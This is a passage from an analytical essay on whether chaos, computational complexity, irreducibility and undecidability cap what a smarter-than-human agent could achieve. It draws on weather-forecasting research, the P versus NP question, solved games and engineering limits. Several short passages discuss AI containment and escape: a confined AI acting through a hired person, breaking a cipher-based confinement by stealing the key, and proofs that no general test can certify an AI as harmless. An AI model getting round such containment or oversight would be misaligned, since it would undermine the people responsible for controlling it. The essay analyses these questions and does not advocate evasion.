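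They offer the list as a starting point for discussion, with three caveats. It is hard to prove that systems with many variables, including most of those we care about, are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos or make it irrelevant. It is also sometimes possible to control which chaotic pattern occurs. They reject Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

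Chaos would prevent anyone from predicting a person by running a copy of their brain, but it is much weaker evidence against building a mind as capable as a person's. A copy that stops matching the original within a second could still think just as well, just as identical twins are equally capable without having the same thoughts. Heninger and Johnson suggest that brains may need chaos for some useful ability that computers would struggle to reproduce, but nobody has identified such an ability.

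### How far ahead can anyone predict the weather?

The weather is the standard example of chaos, but the limit on predicting it is much less certain than the limit in pinball. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids look random to any observer even though their equations are deterministic. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so an error in a small eddy doubles quickly and then spreads to larger and larger ones.

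This would be a stricter limit than the one in pinball. In the horizon formula, T keeps growing as measurements improve, although slowly. In Lorenz's theory it approaches a fixed maximum. In a common model of turbulence, each halving of the smallest eddies we can observe buys about 63% as much extra time as the halving before. If the first halving buys one hour, then an endless series of them buys

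1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 hours.

*Why Can't We Predict the Weather More Than 2 Weeks in Advance?* (Lutsko, 2019) gives a similar illustration, in which refining a forecast model's grid from 10 km to 5 km adds only a little lead time, and going to 2.5 km adds even less. Lorenz put rough numbers into his theory and got a limit of about two weeks.

Lorenz's theory depends on how energy is divided between large and small eddies. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for an energy distribution that critics think doesn't fit those equations. If small eddies have less energy than he assumed, they may be no faster than large ones, and then there is no fixed limit on how far ahead the flow can be predicted.

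Shen's *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the two-week figure to an older source, a 1960s finding that errors in an early model of the global atmosphere doubled about every five days. At that rate, an error goes through 2.8 doublings in two weeks and grows sevenfold. A forecast therefore lasts two weeks if its starting error is a seventh of the largest tolerable one, and halving the starting error would add another five days. For this reason, Shen treats two weeks as a hypothesis rather than a universal limit. But five days is too long a doubling time for small weather systems, since *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) points out that it is only an upper limit on how long errors take to double.

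In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) collect later estimates and add a much longer one of their own.

| Basis of the estimate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Five-day doubling time in an early global model | About 2 weeks |
| Starting errors ten times smaller than today's, middle latitudes | About 15 days |
| Nearly identical runs of a detailed model, middle latitudes | 17 days |
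| The same, tropics | More than 20 days |
| Averages over many forecasts | About 23 days |
| Starting conditions adjusted with hindsight (Vonich and Hakim) | 27.5 days of useful skill, traces up to 33 |

### The 30-day claim

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather to make forecasts. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared it with the weather that followed. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in records of the atmosphere.

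Nobody can forecast this way, because it requires knowing the weather in advance. Vonich and Hakim claim only that some starting states produce forecasts that stay accurate for about a month. They argue that if tiny errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no such states should exist.

However, GraphCast may have too little of the error growth that is supposed to cause the limit. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for a year and found that the stable ones remove small disturbances added to their inputs. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, report that four newer models reproduce the fast early growth of small errors poorly. Their evidence is limited, because they used a single starting date and, at a scale of 400 km, three of the models began with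 errors that were already as large as they could get. Only the fourth model could have shown fast growth at that scale, and it did not.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the missing growth to training data that leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather, another AI model, comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and lacks the fast growth. The 1-hour version shows something like that growth, but its forecasts are skilful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser versions learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without inheriting their errors. They don't claim that the 1-hour version's error growth is fully realistic, because that version produces too much variation at the smallest scales.

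The missing growth doesn't by itself refute Vonich and Hakim, because they compared their forecasts with real weather, which includes all the small eddies. A more serious problem is that the adjusted starting states may compensate for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the record. When Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from the same adjusted states, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

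In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the forecast error over ten days by 76%, about as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state, so a good fit doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. In another test, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. On their own, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by only 31%, which suggests that much of the original gain came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, and ask where meaningful improvement ends and overfitting begins.

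In pinball, the rate of error growth follows from the shape of the disks, so the limit on prediction is close to a theorem. For the atmosphere, researchers have to estimate the rate from models that each leave something out, and their estimates of the limit range from two weeks to about a month. The weather limit is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two. This hardly matters to the question of whether an AI could forecast a storm a year ahead, since all the estimates are far shorter than a year.

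### Succeeding without the prediction

Heninger's own account of professional pinball is a counterexample to his claim that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that performs consistently well. Good players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They keep the ball away from the parts of the board where its motion is chaotic. The 12-bounce limit applies to forecasting an untouched ball between three disks and doesn't determine the highest possible score.

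Critics of the chaos argument reply that a planner can compare plans and reject any that depend on an impossible prediction. A coastal city, for example, can build a sea wall without knowing the date of the next storm. Critics add that people have built cities and flown to the Moon in the same chaotic world, so chaos alone doesn't imply that the ceiling on what intelligence can achieve is near the human level. Showing that would require evidence that people have already found most of the useful predictable patterns.

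A planner can also take new measurements along the way. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to steer a chaotic system with small pushes. Such a system repeatedly passes close to regular patterns but doesn't stay in them. Their method is to wait until the system is near the desired pattern, then correct it slightly on every cycle.

Pinball numbers show why this works. Suppose we want the ball to bounce back and forth along a fixed line, and each bounce multiplies its distance x from that line by 5. We measure x with an error of at most δ and push the ball by −5 times the measured value. The new distance is at most

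|5x − 5(x ± δ)| = 5δ.

If δ is a tenth of a millimetre, the ball stays within half a millimetre of the line for as long as we keep correcting it. With the same precision, we can predict only about three bounces of an untouched ball. Small pushes are effective because the ball's path is sensitive to small changes, and that same sensitivity makes the path hard to predict.

Controlling the ball, though, requires a sensor and some way to push it at every bounce, before the error grows too large. In Heninger's simplified game, the player can do nothing after the launch. AI Impacts mentions cloud seeding as a partial way to control the weather, and notes that steering it would require daily adjustments. Other people may also be pushing in a different direction, and a clever agent with slow or weak tools could lose to a simpler one with better tools.

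The statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its details aren't. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer there than January. Lorenz (1975) distinguished predicting how the climate will fluctuate from predicting how its long-run statistics respond to changed conditions. The second kind of prediction doesn't require knowing the weather on any particular day. Heninger and Johnson agree that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns we have missed, but they warn that in some systems the statistics also change chaotically or depend on how the system started, so even averages can be unpredictable.

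### Which goals chaos caps

Chaos limits how well an agent can achieve a goal when every available plan depends on a particular outcome beyond the prediction horizon and the agent can't make corrections in the meantime. The table applies this test to several goals.

| Goal | Does chaos cap it? |
|---|---|
| Forecast rain in one town on one day next year | Yes, on every current estimate |
| Set off a long chain of events with one remark and never intervene again | Yes, if the result has to be a specific one |
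| Predict everything one person will do tomorrow | Probably in detail, though habits remain predictable |
| Persuade a large share of a population | Not by itself, because average responses may be enough |
| Get a high score at pinball | No, a player can avoid the chaotic regions |
| Win at chess or find flaws in software | No, because the rules fix the result of each step exactly |

The second row matters most in the debate about AI. Heninger and Johnson describe a story in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which starts a chain of events that no human could follow and ends with factories building weapons. Chaos makes that plan hopeless for any mind, but it doesn't stop an AI that hires someone by email, reads the reply and changes its instructions when something goes wrong.

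## Computational complexity and irreducibility

Chaotic systems are unpredictable because nobody can measure their starting state precisely enough. Other problems are hard even when we have all the relevant information, because every known method of solving them takes too many steps. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem: given some cities and the distances between them, find the shortest round trip that visits each city once.

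The obvious method is to measure every route. With n cities and a fixed starting point, there are (n − 1)! orders in which to visit the others. Each route has the same length in both directions, which leaves

(n − 1)!/2

routes to check. Suppose a computer checks a billion routes a second and has one day.

| Computer | Routes checked in a day | Most cities it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| A billion routes a second | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 17 |
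| A thousand times faster | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ | 20 |
| A billion times faster | 8.6 × 10²² | 24 |

For the traveling salesman problem, a better algorithm can add more cities to what is solvable than a thousandfold faster computer, which adds only three if it checks every route. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method that takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because it stores the best way of covering each group of cities instead of working it out again for every route. At a billion steps a second, it could handle 35 cities in a day, given enough memory. But 2ⁿ still grows exponentially, so a thousandfold faster computer would add only ten more.

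### P, NP and the argument from hardness

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Is there a round trip through all of these cities shorter than 1,000 km?" is in NP, since anyone can add up the distances along a proposed route. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it has a yes-or-no answer.

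Most researchers suspect that P and NP differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but decades of effort have not produced a proof either way.

Keith Adams's essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), published on an investment firm's website, uses complexity theory to argue that there is a limit to what AI can do. Adams points out that the theory classifies problems rather than solvers, so a hardness result applies to every possible program, however intelligent. He expects AI systems to run into hard problems wherever people do. He also suggests deliberately confining AI behind such problems, much as cryptographers design ciphers that an attacker can break only by solving a hard problem.

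A proof of hardness, like the limits from chaos, would cover even strategies nobody has thought of. Adams concedes that P versus NP is open, but considers the chance of a fast algorithm tiny. Even if he is right, it takes several more steps to get from "this problem is hard" to "a smarter agent would gain little".

### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It implies that, unless P = NP, any fast algorithm fails on some inputs, and it leaves open how common those inputs are. A commenter in Hacker News' *Complexity No Bar to AI* names the travelling salesman as a problem that is hard in the worst case and much easier on average. (The commenter's other example, linear programming, is a mistake, because that problem is in P.)

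3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition, or clause, has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". When a random list has few clauses, programs usually find a solution quickly. The hardest random lists have about 4.3 clauses per variable, which is roughly the ratio at which lists go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one.

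Adams's proposal to confine AI depends on a cipher that is hard to break for nearly every key, which NP-hardness doesn't guarantee. Cryptographers therefore rely on further conjectures about typical cases. An agent could also get around a perfect cipher by stealing the key.

### Nearly the best

An agent seldom needs the best answer. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes the search for the shortest tour through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was at most 69 units too long, or less than 0.01%. In May 2004, after computation totalling the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, they proved that his tour was the shortest.

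Defenders of richness can use this to show that NP-hardness is a weak obstacle to good performance, but it doesn't support the claim that returns stay high. In June 2003, Helsgaun's route was known to be at most 69 units longer than the shortest possible route, and it was in fact optimal, so a superintelligence could not have improved on it. Where good approximations are easy to compute, both people and machines can get close to the optimum, which leaves little room for improvement.

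Some problems are hard even to solve approximately. Suppose every clause in a 3-SAT list names three different variables, and each variable is set by a coin toss. A clause fails only if all three of its variables come out wrong, which has a probability of 1/8, so on average 7/8 of the clauses hold. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to beat 7/8 by any fixed margin, even on lists where all the clauses could hold together. So if P ≠ NP, tossing coins does about as well on average as any fast algorithm can guarantee, however clever its designer. The result limits only what an algorithm can guarantee for every list, and programs do much better than 7/8 on many lists that people want to solve.

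A proof that a game is hard to solve may be little help in predicting who will win it, as chess shows. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in a version of chess on an n × n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. Their result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. Yet chess programs easily beat the best human players on the ordinary board without playing perfectly. One reason is that the theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as the board gets larger, while the ordinary board is fixed at 64 squares. More importantly, a player only has to beat an opponent who can't solve the game either.

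### "Complexity no Bar to AI"

Critics of AI risk sometimes argue that AI will soon run out of room to improve, because many algorithms need steeply more computing power for slightly larger problems. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen answers that this argument depends on many questionable premises. Gwern also says these critics ignore that an AI can acquire more resources, that constant factors matter, and that a small advantage in intelligence may bring a disproportionate reward.

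Constant factors are the fixed multipliers that complexity theory leaves out. An algorithm that takes 100n² steps and one that takes n² steps belong to the same class, but a problem that takes the second a day takes the first 100 days. An agent could gain a lot by reducing constant factors without moving any problem to a different class.

Small advantages bring disproportionate rewards mainly in contests. A side with a 55% chance of winning each independent round will win a match of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and one of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9% of the time. If complexity kept an AI's advantage in each round small, the AI could still win almost every long match. The AI gains this much only if the rounds are independent and the overall winner takes the prize. In parcel delivery, by contrast, being 1% more efficient cuts costs by about 1%.

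A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* accepts that there are many exceptions but defends complexity as "a decent heuristic". The commenter recommends considering how hard it is to find an approximate answer on average, instead of an exact answer in the worst case. By this standard, route planning is easy despite being NP-hard, and breaking a good cipher is hard, because a random key is hard to find and a nearly correct key is usually useless. The commenter also observes that if complexity ruled out general intelligence, people wouldn't have it.

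The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern, claiming that complexity theory is of no practical use in working out the bounds on AI, since its results mostly concern the limiting behaviour of fully general solutions. That seems too strong, given how much practical security depends on nobody being able to solve certain problems. The heuristic in the LessWrong reply is more useful, but it only indicates where returns are likely to be low and doesn't prove that they are.

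### A conjectured limit that may have fallen

Many limits that people cite from complexity theory are conjectures. One of the most widely used was the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT with n variables, where trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found better algorithms, the best of which took about 1.31ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.39n). ETH states that such progress must stop somewhere. In the wording of *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), there is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

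2^(cn) × L^O(1),

where L is the length of the input and L^O(1) means some fixed power of L. To refute it, someone has to show that every c, however small, is achievable.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had done this. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the two algorithms as

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

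The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually drops below cn for any c > 0. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, log log n / √(log n) is still 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The claims have strong support but have not finished independent review. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the machine check of OpenAI's proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which would still refute ETH. People also have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo,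 Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise a review, which doesn't seem to have produced a published verdict yet.

Specialists describe the result with varying confidence. Brunner and colleagues treat ETH as false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the preprints "claim to refute" it, and Genewein and colleagues call them "candidate refutations". It seems reasonable to regard ETH as probably false.

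Even if the proofs hold, these algorithms won't let anyone solve larger 3-SAT problems. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates, in a simplified model, that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The proofs wouldn't settle P versus NP either, since the new running time is still far above any fixed power of n.

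Much of the research based on ETH would still hold with small changes. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It rules out a time of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0, where L is again the length of the input, but clauses can now have any length. The new algorithms don't violate it, because their exponent, n log log n / √(log n), eventually becomes larger than n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0. Under ETH, for example, no algorithm could find a round trip through the n points of certain flat networks in 2^o(√n) steps, meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis gives an almost equally strong result, ruling out 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) steps. Brunner and colleagues also list still weaker conjectures to use if this one is false too.

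| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Perfect play in n × n chess takes exponential time | Proved |
| No program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop | Proved |
| P ≠ NP | Conjectured, and most researchers believe it |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis | Conjectured |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Probably false, with AI-made refutations under review |

The main evidence for ETH was that decades of searching had not produced a fast enough algorithm. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of evidence because it is based on the methods people have tried. Not all experts had relied on it. Williams had publicly doubted ETH for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised. The episode is a reason to trust proved limits more than conjectured ones, and it weakens Adams's description of complexity theory as a field of settled theorems. But it shows only that a limit was slightly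 different from what most people had thought. AI is also producing claims about new limits. Eurasia Review mentions a claimed proof that VP and VNP, which are algebraic counterparts of P and NP, differ.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram approaches the subject from very simple programs. In his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he studies rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 30, if black is 1 and white is 0,

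new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

OR gives 1 if either value is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. Starting from a single black cell, the first rows are:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

The cells in Rule 30's middle column run 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continue with no apparent pattern. Nobody has published a formula that gives the millionth cell. The straightforward way to find it is to fill in the rows above, which contain about a trillion cells. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut gives its outcome faster than running it step by step. When he offered prizes in 2019 for proofs about the column, irreducibility was still a conjecture even in this simple case.

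Irreducible processes can have what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility, features that we can predict without doing all the work. Rule 30 has some near its left edge. From row 2 onwards, every row starts with 1, 1, 0. The rule then gives the fourth cell from the left as

1 XOR (0 OR its old value),

which always reverses it. It is 0 in row 2, 1 in row 3 and 0 in row 4, so it must be 0 in row 1,000,000. Science looks for such pockets, and Wolfram thinks there are always more to find. A smarter agent could gain by finding them sooner, but where there is none to find, it has to do the same computation as everyone else and can only do it faster.

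Irreducibility limits what an agent can foresee. If an agent's plan depends on the exact behaviour of an irreducible system, such as a market full of interacting programs, the agent has to simulate the system to predict it, however intelligent the agent is. It may not have a fast enough computer, and may then have to wait to see what the system does.

Irreducibility also limits what people can foresee about the agent. An AI is a program too, and there may be no quicker way to learn what it will do than to run it. By then it has already acted, unless the engineers have run a copy in a simulation that includes everything the AI will meet. According to Wolfram, people could restrict AI to programs whose behaviour they can predict, but they would give up much of what computation can do. So someone who cites irreducibility as a reason not to fear a smarter agent also has to accept that it makes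 the agent harder to check in advance.

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, tries to prove a strong version of this, that every truly autonomous system has some future behaviour nobody can determine in advance. The proof is unconvincing. Azadi defines a process as irreducible if the shortest program that produces its output from its input is about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the process is itself a program that produces that output, and its length stays the same however long it runs. So no long computation by a short program counts as irreducible, which would exclude Rule 30.

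Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed the dangers of AI on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in November 2024, and spent much of the time on what it means for a machine to want something. That question matters for irreducibility because Yudkowsky treats success as a pocket of reducibility. He thinks we can be confident that a smarter agent will succeed even though we can't predict its actions. This is correct for chess programs, because we know that they aim at checkmate and have seen them reach it. If we can't say what a machine wants, or whether it wants anything, we have much less reason to expect any part of its behaviour to be predictable.

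### Undecidable questions

Some questions about programs can't be answered by any general method. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This kind of limit applies even to Wolfram's rows of cells. Matthew Cook proved that one of the simplest rules, Rule 110, can carry out any computation, so no method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour.

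In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that people can't contain a superintelligence. Their argument has three steps:

1. Suppose a procedure could tell, for every program and input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T that is harmless to run, and write a new program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem. No such procedure can exist.

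The proof rules out a single test that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proving what a particular program will do. A program that prints "hello" and ends is clearly harmless, and Dullien's proof about his small password server covered every sequence of requests. Engineers could also decide to run only programs that come with a proof of safety, though they would then reject some harmless ones. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a modern AI system, because these systems are large and obscure and harm is hard to define. Those difficulties are separate from the halting problem, which would remain even if we solved them.

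Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, also disputes how far the result extends. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Alfonseca and colleagues used it to conclude that nobody can test whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox argues that the theorem doesn't automatically apply, because a trait such as being intelligent or contained isn't always a property of that kind. He accepts that proofs may be possible for certain systems and traits, such as letting people switch the system off.

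Fox notes that predictions of the form "no machine will ever do X" have a poor record, but he still predicts that no machine will break the laws of physics or compute something that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can't. A superintelligence therefore can't solve the halting problem either. It is hard to think of a practical goal that this limit rules out, since an agent that wants to use a program only needs to know about that program.

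Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, tries to combine this kind of limit with chaos. He starts from the prediction horizon of a chaotic system and from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent set of rules for proving statements about arithmetic leaves some of them unsettled. He argues that no agent that reasons by computation can work out its own prediction horizon for every chaotic environment. He only sketches a proof and claims no new result about incompleteness or chaos. His conclusion, like that of Alfonseca and colleagues, applies to a method that must work in every case. The calculation can be easy for a single environment, such as the pinball bouncing between three disks.

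## Measuring the gap between human performance and the best possible

Limits from chaos and complexity theory apply to every agent, but they don't show how much a smarter agent could gain, because people may already be close to them. Helsgaun's traveling-salesman tour of Sweden, for example, was already the shortest possible. To measure the room for improvement, we need to know both how well people do and how well any agent could do.

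Write H for the best human result in a domain, R for the best result so far by a person or a machine, V* for the best possible result, and B for a limit that someone has proved. If higher is better, then

H ≤ R ≤ V* ≤ B,

and headroom is V* − H. There are four common ways to estimate it:

- **Known optimum.** If someone has solved the domain, we know V* and can subtract H from it.
- **Proved bound.** If we know only B, headroom is at most B − H.
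- **Moving records.** If a machine beats the best human result, headroom is at least R − H.
- **Handicap.** If a stronger player can give up pieces or other resources and still win half the games, what it gives up shows how far ahead it is.

### Solved games

In tic-tac-toe, H and V* are equal. Checkers is much larger, with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that it is also a draw if both sides play perfectly.

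They worked backwards from the end of the game, as in the tic-tac-toe search, and found the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Another program then searched forwards from the opening until every line of play it needed reached a position with a known value. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or one in five million of the total. They could skip the rest because a player who has one good reply doesn't need to know the value of the others.

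Marion Tinsley, the best human checkers player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and in 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, the program that Schaeffer's group had built. A perfect player need never lose, because no opponent can force more than a draw from the starting position. Judged by results, Tinsley's headroom was therefore close to zero, though a perfect player might have set him harder problems than his mostly human opponents did. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human.

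For Rubik's Cube, performance is the number of moves in a solution, so lower is better. In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues showed that each of the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, counting any turn of one face as a move. They divided the positions into 2.2 billion sets and used symmetry to reduce the number they had to solve to about 56 million. They accepted any solution of at most 20 moves instead of looking for the shortest, which is about 10,000 times faster for random positions on a desktop computer.

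Kociemba's *Two-Phase-Algorithm and God's Algorithm* (2018) gives an average of about 17.7 moves for the shortest solutions to 100,000 random Rubik's Cube positions. The best human average over three solves is 19.33 moves, according to Guinness World Records' *Fewest average moves to complete a 3x3x3 rotating puzzle cube*. Wong Chong Wen achieved it in March 2026 with solutions of 18, 19 and 21 moves. This record is about 1.6 moves, or 9%, above the optimal average. Record averages owe something to luck, and the winners listed on the World Cube Association's *FMC World 2026* page averaged 20.00. People who follow a memorised method typically need more than 40 moves, so the gap depends heavily on which people we measure and how much time they have.

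Computers have solved every chess position with up to six pieces and stored the results in tables, though the full game remains unsolved. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used these tables to check 24.6 million moves by amateurs, in games with three minutes a side, and 880,000 moves by the world's strongest players. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

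Let β be the share of legal moves in a position that are mistakes. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular mistake. The chance of a mistake is then

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

This formula fits the data fairly well, with c at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. If half the legal moves are mistakes, it gives an error rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. If nine in ten are mistakes, the rates are 38% and 8%. A top player who faces ten of these harder positions in a row will make at least one mistake about 58% of the time, if the errors are independent. So even the strongest players can have a lot of room to improve over a whole ending, although they choose well on most single moves.

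A known optimum doesn't fully measure what a smarter agent could achieve, because it leaves out the mistakes real opponents make. Schaeffer and colleagues note that if someone makes a losing mistake, their proof doesn't necessarily show how to punish it. A program that only followed the proof would never lose, but it might beat people less often than a player who set traps would.

### Limits from physics and information theory

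Engineers rarely know the best possible design, but sometimes they know a limit that no design can pass. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that, at a given data rate and noise level, reliable communication requires a minimum signal strength. Error-correcting codes add bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. *Channel Coding* reports one code with a theoretical threshold 0.0045 decibels above Shannon's limit, or about 0.1% more power than the minimum. In a simulation, another code came within 0.040 decibels of the limit, or 0.9%.

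The simulated code worked on blocks of ten million bits, so a receiver would have to wait for a whole block to arrive before decoding it. Getting this close with short messages is harder. The codes were modified versions of ones that Robert Gallager invented in the early 1960s and most engineers neglected until the 1990s. Much of the room for improvement therefore lay in an option that people already knew about but had not fully explored.

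For engines that turn heat into work, the limit is Carnot's. With temperatures measured from absolute zero, an engine can convert at most

1 − (temperature of the surroundings / temperature of the heat source)

of the heat. For a source at 1,600°C and surroundings at 15°C, this is 1 − 288/1,873, or about 85%. The most efficient gas power station of its type reached 64.18% in 2024, according to Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant*. That seems to leave 20 percentage points of headroom. But Carnot's formula assumes that all the heat enters at the highest temperature, and in a real power station much of it enters at lower ones. Hartmut Spliethoff, an energy engineer quoted in *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency*, puts the upper limit for thermal power stations at around 65%. Measured against his figure, headroom is less than one point, though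 his figure is an engineering judgement and Carnot's limit is a theorem.

William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the corresponding limit for solar cells in 1961. A cell made from one light-absorbing material can't use photons with less than a certain amount of energy, and it wastes any excess as heat. Later calculations with measured sunlight put the limit at about 33.2% efficiency. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists new records for silicon and for perovskite, a newer material. A chart from NLR, an American government laboratory, gives the record for gallium arsenide.

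| Technology | Best result | Limit | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code, theoretical threshold | 0.0045 dB above limit | Shannon's | 0.1% extra power | *Channel Coding* |
| Error-correcting code, simulated | 0.040 dB above limit | Shannon's | 0.9% extra power | *Channel Coding* |
| Gas power station | 64.18% | Carnot's, about 85% at the temperatures above | 20 points | Guinness World Records |
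| Silicon solar cell, 140 cm² | 28.1% | Shockley and Queisser's, 33.2% | 5.1 points | pv magazine |
| Perovskite solar cell, 0.05 cm² | 28.0% | The same | 5.2 points | pv magazine |
| Gallium arsenide solar cell | 29.1% | The same | 4.1 points | NLR |

The perovskite record comes from a cell about two millimetres across, and much larger perovskite panels reach only 19.3%. Laboratory records can therefore be far ahead of what people can manufacture, and a smarter agent might gain more by closing that gap than by improving the record.

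A bound can also be too narrow. pv magazine reports that cells with a layer of perovskite on silicon have reached 35.2%, which is above the 33.2% limit for a single material. The top layer absorbs the more energetic light and the silicon absorbs much of the rest, so the cell wastes less. With an unlimited number of layers and concentrated sunlight, the theoretical limit rises to 86.8%. Someone who used the single-material limit to measure the headroom of solar power in general would have greatly underestimated it. The same mistake is possible with power stations, since Carnot's limit doesn't apply to fuel cells, which make electricity from fuel without first turning it into heat.

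### Records that keep moving

For many problems in mathematics, nobody knows the optimum, and the only proved bounds are far from the best results so far. A new record then shows that the old one was not the best possible.

Matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers into a third, is a good example because computers do it constantly. The school method needs 64 multiplications for 4 × 4 grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut for 2 × 2 grids that, applied twice, reduces this to 49. In 2025 Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 grid sizes and beat it for 14.

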